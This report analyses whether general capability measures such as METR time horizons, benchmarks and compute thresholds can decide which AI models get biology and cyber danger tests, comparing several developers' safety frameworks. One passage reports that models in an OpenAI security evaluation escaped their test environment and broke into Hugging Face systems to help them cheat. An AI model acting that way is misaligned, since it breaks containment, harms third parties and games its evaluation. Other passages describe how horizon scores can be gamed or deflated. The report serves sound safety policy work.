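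Developers' own trials also mostly measure written plans, and their results vary. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the main ones. In 2024, Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts using Claude 3. In 2025, it reported that participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people and saw no evidence of uplift, but a trial that small could detect only a very large effect. The same limit applies to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot in which beginners used OpenAI's o1.

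Trials with 2026 models are still rare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either a pre-release version of the developer's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3. The developer concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it compared the two models with each other instead of with the internet, it had few participants and an extreme outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

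The evidence shows that advice from models of 2025 or earlier clearly improves novices' written work and improves their laboratory work modestly at most. No published laboratory trial seems to have given novices 2026 models. The earlier null result is weak evidence about how much these newer models would help, especially now that bad advice looks like one of its main causes.

### Experts with advice

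Trained people may benefit more from the same answers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues offer the same explanation for why AI seems to help working scientists more than the novices in their trial. They found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more, but all the participants were close to beginners.

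In OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, the accuracy of written answers rose by 0.88 points out of ten among biologists with doctorates and 0.25 among students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a clearer effect. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on hazardous planning tasks with a model and 0.37 without one, though no plan was fully workable.

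These trials also stopped at the written plan, and there is no comparable laboratory trial with experts. Experts already have the practical skill, the equipment and often the access, so fewer obstacles remain once they have correct advice. They are therefore the most worrying users of a model that has knowledge but no autonomy, and the model's short time horizon offers almost no reassurance in their case. However, far fewer people have such training, and most of them do not want to hurt anyone.

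### People running agents

When a person hands over whole stretches of work, the model's ability to finish them starts to matter, but it may not need to be able to work alone for the length of the project. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a harmless example from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments on protein production, and a robotic laboratory ran them. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, about 40% below the previous record.

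The project lasted six months, while METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about three and a half hours. People had chosen the goal, set the limits and divided the work into six rounds, so GPT-5 never had to manage the whole project. They also improved some of the materials, which accounts for part of the gain. A novice couldn't have done any of this or supplied the robots.

In computer security, the person can contribute much less, as RAND's experiment with a coding agent showed. The most useful measure for this threat model is the AI model's time horizon on tasks from the same field. A general time horizon is a rough substitute, and will understate the danger whenever a capable operator can break a long job into short ones.

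### Models acting alone

An uneven skill profile is most reassuring when the model has no human help. Morris and colleagues argue that a highly uneven system may be unable to carry out a complex plan across several fields unless people fill its gaps. It would then arguably pose less risk of *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Morris and colleagues say this hypothesis needs testing, and also warn that a system with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense could cause accidents.

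Missing skills protect against harm only when the harmful task requires them. Being unable to do laboratory work doesn't prevent a model from carrying out a cyberattack, which takes place entirely on computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that would help them cheat. People had set the original task, but the models found the vulnerability, gained higher privileges and moved between machines largely by themselves.

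For models acting alone, a long time horizon is a warning sign, and a short one was somewhat reassuring in early 2025, when the best models' horizons were about an hour. A biological attack would still need someone to do the physical work, or a laboratory that follows instructions without asking questions. But if a person is willing to provide either, the model's dependence on people offers no protection.

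## Which screening schemes rely on general metrics?

When a model only gives advice and a person does the rest, a general score is a poor measure of the danger. Several published schemes still use such a score to decide which models get domain tests. Others use it only to schedule the tests, or to measure autonomy as a danger in its own right. Only a scheme that exempts models with low scores can let a dangerous model skip domain tests altogether.

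### Microsoft's leading indicators

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a general screen. The scheme applies to models that fall under the frontier-model rules of a law such as the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

Microsoft also includes any model that it fine-tunes (trains further) with more than a third of the computing used to train the base model. If it doesn't know that amount for another company's model, it sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in training), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The limit depends only on how much training Microsoft adds, so a short run on virology papers could improve a model's knowledge of viruses while staying far below it.

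Microsoft then runs benchmarks for six general capabilities, which it regards as precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Each benchmark must meet three conditions. The best models should typically score below 70% on it, so that a better model can stand out. It should measure an advanced capability such as mathematical reasoning, not an application such as predicting financial markets. It should also have enough questions to even out the variation in a model's answers. On 100 questions, a model that gets about half right can easily score five points higher or lower by chance, compared with two or three points on 400 questions.

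The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, and the best score is about 54%, so it is hard enough and probably long enough. But it measures expertise in one field, so it would not fit well in a list of general capabilities.

Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, and again when that phase ends. It repeats the screen after post-training, which shapes how the model answers and reasons, and before deployment. After that, it screens the model at least every six months. The earlier version that METR quoted in December 2025 did not include the check after post-training. That check matters because developers usually teach models to reason at length in post-training, and reasoning models did far better than others on the ChemIQ chemistry questions.

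Any model that demonstrates "frontier capabilities" in the screen goes on to a deeper assessment. Microsoft gives no cutoff score, so outsiders can't work out which models would qualify. If "frontier" means close to the best models at the time, the cutoff also rises every few months. A model that needed domain tests in 2025 might then be exempt from them in 2026, although it would be no less dangerous.

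In the deeper assessment, Microsoft tests the model for each dangerous capability on its list, with outside experts where appropriate. It also considers what the model adds beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download. It then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. A high or critical rating requires further review and stronger safeguards before release. Microsoft has not yet set these levels for loss of control and harmful manipulation, two recent additions to the list.

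Microsoft describes elicitation only as part of this deeper assessment, where testers may fine-tune the model or give it better tools. A model that scored low in the screen because of a poor setup might therefore never be tested with a better one.

Microsoft calls general benchmarks currently the "most useful leading indicator" of high-risk capabilities, but offers no data for this claim. It plans to move the screen toward direct assessment of hazards as evaluations mature, which suggests that it sees the general screen as a stand-in for better tests. The screen already draws partly on Microsoft's threat analyses, which identify technical bottlenecks that help rule out certain attack scenarios early. But Microsoft doesn't explain how a general benchmark would show that a particular bottleneck remains.

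### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that developers can adapt if their models are well behind the best. It combines a general metric with two other checks. A developer may rely on low-cost tests only while its models meet every condition in this table:

| Condition | What the developer checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
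| Below the general threshold | All general scores are below set limits, which should be lower than the best scores of early 2024 | Factual questions, mathematics, programming |
| Below the pre-hazard thresholds | All scores in hazardous fields are well below those of experts and leading models | ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench for biology, eyeballvul for finding software flaws, LiveCodeBench for AI research |
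| No special chemical or biological training | The training data contain no more of this material than is typical for a language model | Biological sequences |

METR leaves the limits blank but gives scores for comparison. On ProtocolQA, for example, human experts scored 79%, o1-preview scored 73.1% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A developer that wanted a cautious limit would set it well below all of these.

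If a model fails any one of the three conditions, the fuller measures take effect even if it passes the other two, because the failed check may be the only one that measures the danger. The light measures depend on a claim that the model is safe, and each condition supports a different part of that claim. A low general score makes it less likely that the model has a dangerous skill nobody has tested for, while a low biology score makes it less likely that the model is unusually good at biology for its general level. Neither score is much use for a model trained on genetic sequences, which might design proteins well but answer questions in English badly.

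Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three checks misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. Under this rule, the three together would miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of dangerous models, but would wrongly flag 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of harmless ones. Real checks don't err independently, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the drop in missed models and the rise in false flags would both be smaller. Missing a dangerous model is usually the worse error, and METR says it sets the example limits conservatively for that reason.

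The developer also uses its results to forecast how much more training would take its models over a limit, and tells its staff and an outside auditor when that might happen. Once a model crosses a limit, the developer tests more thoroughly for the hazardous capabilities. It repeats the tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the *effective compute* of the last one tested. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in training methods.

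General scores still have a role at this stage, because a developer may sometimes argue that a model lacks a capability by comparing its general abilities with those of one that has already gone through the tests. That argument has the same weakness as a general screen.

### Magic's coding score

Magic, a company that builds AI models for programming, relies on a much narrower metric. Its AGI Readiness Policy, which METR quotes, sets a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. If a model exceeds that score at the end of a training run, Magic commits to adding a full system of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to the policy before developing the model much further or releasing it.

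These tests cover cyberattack, AI research, autonomous replication and "potentially" help with biological weapons. Magic's biological threat model includes an AI that gives expert guidance to a non-expert. So a programming score helps determine when Magic prepares tests of whether its model can give such guidance.

This trigger is less odd for Magic than it would be for most developers. A company that trains coding models will probably see progress first in their coding scores, and a model that is good at programming but weak in biology would get its biology tests earlier than necessary. The same trigger would be dangerous for a developer whose models were better at biology than at programming, because a model could be capable of helping with a weapon and still score below 50% on coding.

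In the reference scores METR listed for its template, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from spring 2024, so Magic's trigger was close to the level of a leading model of that period. Much smaller models now pass it. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* started from a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 60.79% on a later version of the benchmark, and four days of training on programming problems raised the score to 67.87%. This training presumably taught the model nothing about pathogens, so a coding score can easily rise without any change in biological risk.

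The best models score far higher. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% for its own MAI-Thinking-1. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) gives a top score of 90.52% and classes the benchmark as saturated. LiveCodeBench would now fail Microsoft's 70% rule, since it can no longer separate the best models well. Almost every serious new model also exceeds a fixed trigger of 50%, so the screen saves little work. A fixed trigger at least errs toward too much testing, whereas one that rises with the best models' scores errs toward too little.

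### Task length as a trigger

General benchmarks mostly consist of questions or short problems. Some policies instead use the length of task a model can finish alone, which is closer to METR's time horizon.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached it, Anthropic was to evaluate the model's autonomy further and prepare safeguards earlier. Testing for help with biological weapons did not depend on this checkpoint, because Anthropic had a separate threshold for that. Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026, so the checkpoint is no longer in force.

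A range of hours is hard to apply without a required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on METR's scale. With a slope β of 0.6, it would complete about 70% of two-hour tasks and 41% of eight-hour tasks. Whether that counts as doing "a wide range" of these tasks depends on how many failures the tester will accept.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025) avoids this ambiguity. A model reaches a serious level of cyber risk when it can solve half of the offensive security challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer would then have to strongly protect the model against theft and check the identity of anyone using its advanced cyber abilities. For the measurement, METR cites Petrov and Volkov's contest study. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed all of the AI Security Institute's short-suite tasks of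 that length.

METR wrote the draft as an example of how a company might comply with European rules, and says the draft doesn't represent METR's own recommendations. The eight-hour threshold is a time horizon for cyberattack alone, so poor performance in other fields wouldn't exempt a model from cyber tests.

Microsoft's framework uses task length to rate autonomy itself. A model has low autonomy if it can do a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour. At the medium level, it can do tasks that take a few hours but needs a person to correct complex errors. At the high level, it can do a range of general tasks that take several days and correct such errors itself, or do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. At the critical level, it could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of what people would cost.

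These levels resemble METR's scale, but a model's position on that scale doesn't determine its level. A 50% horizon of several days on computing tasks would be good reason to suspect high autonomy as Microsoft defines it, but wouldn't prove it. The low and medium levels have also quickly become outdated as horizons have grown.

In the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI treated long-range autonomy more cautiously, as a research category, meaning that OpenAI thought it needed more work before it could serve as a formal threshold. OpenAI defined it as the ability to carry out enough steps to cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Here too, autonomy is treated as a possible danger in itself and does not affect whether a model gets biology tests.

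### Computing power and the law

Training compute is an even coarser general metric, because it measures an input to training instead of what the model can do. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP. The European and Californian rules already apply, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

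By a common approximation, pre-training takes six operations per parameter for every token the model reads. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion of its parameters for each token, so it would reach the European threshold after about 48 trillion tokens and the American threshold after about 480 trillion. The result is the same whether the tokens come from novels or virology journals.

Developers like compute thresholds because they can estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to test. A law also needs a threshold that companies can't easily dispute. But a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of ability as training methods improve, since later models can do more with the same amount of computing.

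Microsoft usually screens a model on general benchmarks only if the model exceeds a compute threshold in one of the laws. Microsoft then runs domain tests only if the model does well enough on those benchmarks. A small model that was unusually good at biology could be ruled out at either step, before any domain tests.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, uses general metrics differently. According to the extracts in METR's comparison, signatories run lighter evaluations, often automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, or the access and tools given to people and the model. The results may show that a model needs closer examination earlier than planned.

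Even after a good result, however, signatories must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. In METR's example framework, a developer runs the lighter tests whenever effective compute doubles, after each stage of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools. The developer always assesses the risks of cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. For a company that follows this pattern, a poor general metric could delay the discovery of a dangerous capability during development, but good enough domain tests should still reveal it before release.

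### Which schemes can exempt a model?

Several companies have used general progress to decide when to repeat their tests. Anthropic's former policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged from automated tests in risk-relevant fields, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, small improvements could not add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment.

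Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test its systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Google DeepMind assesses every new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if automated benchmarks or other evaluations show a material improvement.

| Scheme | General metric | What it decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
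| Microsoft's screen | Benchmarks for six capabilities | Whether a model gets domain tests | In force |
| METR's pre-frontier template | General benchmarks, alongside checks on hazardous fields and training data | Whether a model gets fuller domain tests | A template for developers to adopt |
| Magic's trigger | 50% on LiveCodeBench | When Magic must add domain tests to its policy | In METR's December 2025 list of policies |
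| Anthropic's checkpoint | Software tasks of two to eight hours | Whether Anthropic looks more closely at autonomy | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule | Effective compute or six months | When a comprehensive assessment is due | Replaced in February 2026 |
| EU Code's lighter evaluations | Compute, time and other trigger points | When closer assessment begins | In force for signatories |
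| EU, California and New York thresholds | Training compute | Which models the legal duties cover | In force, except New York's |
| Microsoft's autonomy levels | Length and difficulty of tasks | How dangerous the model's autonomy is | In force |

Microsoft's screen is the clearest case in which a low general score can end the process. METR's template can also exempt a model, but only if the checks on hazardous fields and training data also support exempting it. Magic's trigger falls between the two. It requires no domain tests for models below 50%, but Magic also promises to test any model that exceeds the current frontier of coding before releasing it. The compute thresholds can exempt a model from the law's requirements, but the developer can still test it.

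G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, first screens its models with benchmarks relevant to a particular hazard rather than with general metrics. If a model scores lower than another company's model that is definitely below the danger level, G42 presumes that its own is too.

### Why use a general screen at all?

The most obvious reason to rely on general metrics is that more specific tests take more time and resources. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, estimates that comparing models on mostly automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether a model can overcome a specific obstacle to an attack can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. Realistic simulations with human participants need so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

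If domain tests take ten working days per model, a company that produces 50 models a year would need 500 days to test them all. If it first ran a two-day general screen on every model and only five went on to the domain tests, the total would fall to 150 days. The company could spend the time it saves on better tests for the strongest models, including the uplift studies it could not otherwise run.

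The saving matters most to companies that develop many different models. Microsoft points out that it designs many of its models for speed and efficiency rather than advanced capability. A small model that sorts emails probably doesn't need assessment by virologists. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically skip deeper assessment of models they expect to stay well below the frontier in general reasoning and real-world tasks. It considers the early screening sufficient evidence of lower risk, except for models with specialised capabilities, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

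General metrics can also give an early warning. During training, before a model is ready to answer benchmark questions, developers can measure its *perplexity*, which shows how well it predicts the next token in a text. If they see an unexpected improvement, they have time to secure the model against theft, find specialists and plan domain tests before release. The Forum cautions that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from a particular benchmark gain. A sharp break from the pattern of earlier models is still a reason to look more closely.

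Broad tests may even detect a jump in capability that specialist tests miss. A new training method can improve a model at many things at once, including some for which the developer has no specialist test or only a saturated one. A hard general benchmark might then be the only test that shows the improvement.

The best argument for general screens is that developers can't write specific tests for hazards nobody has listed. They can write a biology test only because they have thought of biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that most got close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks concentrated on familiar categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattack.

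A general screen can show that a model has become more capable and might do something new, but it can't identify an unknown hazard. If the developer responds by running the same biology and cyber tests as before, it will miss the new hazard. A general screen therefore helps with unknown hazards only if a high score also leads to an open-ended search, such as asking outside experts to look for unexpected abilities. Microsoft uses such searches to decide which hazards to track, but doesn't explicitly require one when a model scores high on the screen.

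The Forum recognises that a model can match others on general tests and still improve in a narrow, dangerous field. It reports that developers may deliberately send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. But to catch a specialist model with a low general score, a developer might have to set the threshold so low that nearly every model would need further assessment, and the screen would save almost no testing.

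## Would a general trigger have caught the models that crossed domain thresholds?

A general screen for leading models may not need a very low threshold. We can check this against several models that Anthropic and OpenAI have put under stronger safeguards since 2025 because of what they might do in biology or computer security. Both companies ran domain tests on these models regardless of any general screen. But most of the models also have a measured time horizon, so we can work out which of them a trigger based on task length would have flagged for those tests.

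### Five models and their thresholds

| Model | Date | Domain finding | Finding on AI research | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Stronger biological safeguards (precautionary) | Below Anthropic's threshold | 101 minutes |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology (precautionary) | Below OpenAI's threshold | Probably 2 to 3.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High in biology (precautionary) | Below OpenAI's threshold | 214 minutes |
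| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cyber (precautionary) | Below OpenAI's threshold | Probably about 6 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cyber | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October | About a work week, second-hand |

"Precautionary" means that the developer couldn't rule the capability out. Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the biological threshold. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated both as High. It did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cyber. If a trigger had caught one of these models, it would have led to tests with worrying but inconclusive results. Those tests would still have been useful, because without them the developer wouldn't have known it had a reason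 to be careful.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not judge that any of the same four models had reached their thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. OpenAI's was being as useful as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Two of the horizons in the table are based on other models. METR published none for ChatGPT agent, which came out between o3 (121 minutes) and GPT-5 (214 minutes), so its horizon was probably in that range. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the table uses the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee describes Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as twice the GPT-5.2 estimate. Faisal relays the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra from The Information. Including Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, would add little evidence about the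 triggers, because it came after Opus 4.6 and very probably has a longer horizon.

### Triggers of one, four and eight hours

Suppose a company ran domain tests only on models whose 50% horizon had reached a set length.

| Model | 1-hour trigger | 4-hour trigger | 8-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| ChatGPT agent | Caught | Probably missed | Missed |
| GPT-5 | Caught | Probably missed | Missed |
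| GPT-5.3-Codex | Caught | Probably caught | Probably missed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Caught | Caught | Caught |

A one-hour trigger would have caught all five models, and an eight-hour trigger probably only the last.

METR re-estimated the horizons of Opus 4 and GPT-5 in January 2026, months after their release. The earlier values, 86 minutes for Opus 4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, would have given the same results in the table. But the estimates are uncertain enough that these results could be wrong. If we treat METR's original interval for Opus 4 (44 to 144 minutes) as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 12% chance that the model's true horizon was under an hour, compared with about 3% using the newer interval. By the same method, there is more than a one in three chance that GPT-5's true horizon is above four hours.

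All three biology cases have time horizons below four hours, while both cyber cases are probably above it. That may be partly because METR's tasks include security work, so a longer horizon already reflects some of the skill that a cyber test measures. In biology, the trigger has to rely on general ability alone, and a four-hour trigger would probably have missed every biology case in the table.

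A one-hour trigger is also easier to pick in hindsight. Anthropic's former autonomy checkpoint, which never governed its biology tests, used tasks of two to eight hours. Assuming a slope β of 0.6, Opus 4 would have completed about 46% of two-hour tasks and 21% of eight-hour tasks. If biology tests had depended on that checkpoint, Anthropic probably would not have run them on Opus 4.

Even the one-hour trigger looks late if the hazard is expert-level advice rather than crossing a developer's threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to outscore the median virologist. METR's January list gives no time horizon for it, but GPT-4o, a leading model from that spring, had a horizon of five to nine minutes. The first model on the list to reach an hour was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. A company would have needed a trigger of a few minutes to examine the first model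 that gave better answers than a typical virologist.

### How late a high trigger would have been

By METR's figures, the first models to pass a four-hour horizon came out in November 2025, six months after Opus 4, when Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. No model passed eight hours until Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about nine months after Opus 4. A one-hour trigger would only just have started biology tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three months before Opus 4. METR's various combinations of tasks and software gave it horizons between 56 and 60 minutes.

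A trigger that relied on METR's published figures would have fired even later. According to the update log on METR's page, METR added the horizon for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, almost four weeks after the model's release. GPT-5.2 came out in December, and METR added its horizon on 4 February 2026. To use the horizon as a trigger for domain tests before release, developers would have to measure it themselves during training.

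Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about the cost of such delays. They place all dangers on one scale, on which models climb over time. Let y\* be the threshold a tester cares about and yₜ the level that models have really reached. Their r(u) is the sensitivity of the available tests at danger level u. Then

chance of having detected the crossing = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to yₜ.

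The integral adds up the testing effort aimed at levels between the threshold and the models' true level. If the scale is in months of progress and the sensitivity is 0.5 per month throughout, the chance of having noticed the crossing is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, two months after models cross the threshold. After six months it is 95%.

A general screen changes this calculation, because a company's sensitivity to a crossing is zero until the screen triggers domain tests. If the trigger fires six months after the crossing, better biology tests can't shorten that delay. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to the current estimated frontier, which limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

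A model with uneven skills can be at different levels of danger in different fields, so the single scale of danger is a convenient simplification. In May 2025, Opus 4 was close enough to a biology threshold to need safeguards but still below Anthropic's threshold for AI research. A tester would need a separate curve for each field, and a general trigger would then cause a different delay in each.

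### Does the level matter more than the metric?

The Epoch Capabilities Index would probably have given much the same results as METR's time horizon. Replacing one metric with the other at an equivalent level might change a company's trigger date by some weeks, but raising the level from one hour to four would delay it by most of a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, relays a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so going from one hour to four takes about ten points. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, leading models need between eight and nine months to gain that much.

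For leading general models, then, the level at which the trigger is set may matter more than which broad metric the company chooses. These models improve on all such metrics at once, so a trigger based on almost any of them will eventually fire, and its level determines when.

Equal steps on a metric may not be equally hard, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people about 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Outside that range, the results were close to METR's assumption. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

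For triggers of one, four and eight hours, the length is therefore a reasonably good guide to difficulty. A more cautious trigger of ten minutes would lie in the flat region, where a slight improvement or a slight change in the test could make a model cross it. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to catch the models of early 2024.

The choice of metric matters much more when the tasks come from real work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 13% in March. A trigger that required success on half of those tasks would still not have fired in October, a month after GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model at the Critical level in cyber.

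Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on Google's own tasks of about 9 minutes and, after some adjustments of his own, on OpenAI's of about 16 minutes. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. A one-hour trigger would fire on the extrapolated horizons but not on the ones from the companies' own tasks. Naam takes this gap as evidence that such charts exaggerate what AI can do. For screening, it means that a one-hour threshold is usable only if it specifies the test.

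An even more demanding metric would be whether a model's work is good enough for an employer. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that topped its capabilities index. A screen that required models to meet that standard would not have selected any of the six for biology or cyber tests.

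These real-work measures could still serve as screens if the company set a much lower pass level. The sensible way to find that level is to run the measures on models that have already raised concern, such as Opus 4, and set the trigger well below their scores. Setting the level in advance is harder. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By 5 March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. A company that had relied on a forecast like hers to decide when to prepare its domain tests would have had less time than it planned.

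### An illustration with correlated scores

We can't tell from five leading models how often a general screen would miss a hazardous model among all those that companies produce. For a rough idea, we can use a hypothetical population of models whose general and domain scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.8. We count a model as hazardous if its domain score is in the top 10%, and we assume the domain test always identifies such models.

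If the general screen also selects the top 10% of models, it misses about 44% of the hazardous ones, even though the two scores are closely related. This happens because most hazardous models are only just inside the top 10% on the domain score, and many of them have general scores just below the cutoff.

The next table shows what happens when the screen selects more models and when the correlation is only 0.7, close to the typical value Epoch AI found between benchmarks.

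| Models sent to domain tests | Hazardous models missed, correlation 0.8 | Hazardous models missed, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 44% | 53% |
| Top 25% | 14% | 24% |
| Top 50% | 1.7% | 5% |

If a company has 200 models, 20 of them hazardous, and the correlation is 0.8, a screen at the top 10% requires 20 domain tests and misses about nine hazardous models. A screen at the top 25% requires 50 tests and misses about three. A screen at the median requires 100 tests and would usually miss none, but it avoids only half of the testing.

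The table also supports the argument about levels. A company that screens at the top 10%, using a metric with a correlation of 0.7, has a miss rate of 53%. Switching to a metric with a correlation of 0.8 reduces that to 44%. Keeping the old metric and lowering the pass level to the top 25% reduces it to 24%, but this requires two and a half times as many domain tests.

A real screen would probably miss more models than the table suggests. Benchmark scores probably correlate less among the few models at the frontier than across the whole range. The bell curves also leave out models built as specialists, such as those trained on biological sequences, whose domain scores may have almost nothing to do with their general ones. A domain test that sometimes failed would add more misses.

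Defining danger as a fixed share of models, such as the top 10%, also works poorly when all models are improving. By May 2026, a model a year behind the frontier could have been about as capable as Opus 4, yet a trigger of four or eight hours would have exempted it.

### Models that a low trigger still misses

A general trigger has the most trouble with models behind the frontier, and METR has little data on them. When METR moved to its new suite, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. One reason it gave for leaving models out was that they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. Leaving them out makes sense for studying progress, but these are the models for which a screen makes the most difference.

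Some of these are small *distilled* models, meaning they were trained on a larger model's answers. A small model could plausibly learn much of the larger model's specialist knowledge this way without gaining the larger model's ability to finish long tasks. The cyber results for GLM-5.2 show a hint of this pattern, since it kept up with Opus 4.6 on short tasks but not on a long simulated attack. Nobody seems to have measured how virology scores and time horizons change together under distillation.

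Fine-tuning creates a similar problem. Training a model on a few thousand worked examples of failed virology experiments might improve its advice on such experiments, but there is no reason to expect it to help the model debug software for four hours, so a general screen would give almost the same result before and after. If outsiders fine-tune a downloaded model, the original developer won't be able to screen the result.

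A careless test can also hide an agent's ability. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in one of METR's software frameworks and 6.0 minutes in the other. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable framework and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. A company that wants a quick screen might skip this step. Token limits can matter even more. With AISI's higher limit, the leading models' 80% cyber horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14, which would cross a trigger set at either four or eight hours.

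Developers can also influence the horizon through training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, and that most of them were security challenges or machine-learning problems. A developer could buy or generate training material for those kinds of problems. With 14 tasks, each additional success raises the success rate by about seven percentage points. If METR fitted its curve to those tasks alone, with a slope of 0.6, going from seven successes to nine would almost double the horizon. The other tasks in the suite reduce this effect.

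The essay's concern is that such training makes a model look more capable than it is. In a screen, that error would only cause unnecessary tests. A developer that wanted to avoid domain tests would want its model to look less capable, and could leave long software tasks out of its training or make little effort to elicit good performance on them. A model meant for chemists or biologists might also have a low horizon simply because its developer had no commercial reason to improve its programming.

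### When every leading model passes

By 2026, triggers based on METR's scale had the opposite fault, because the tasks had become too easy for the leading models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used in the original horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

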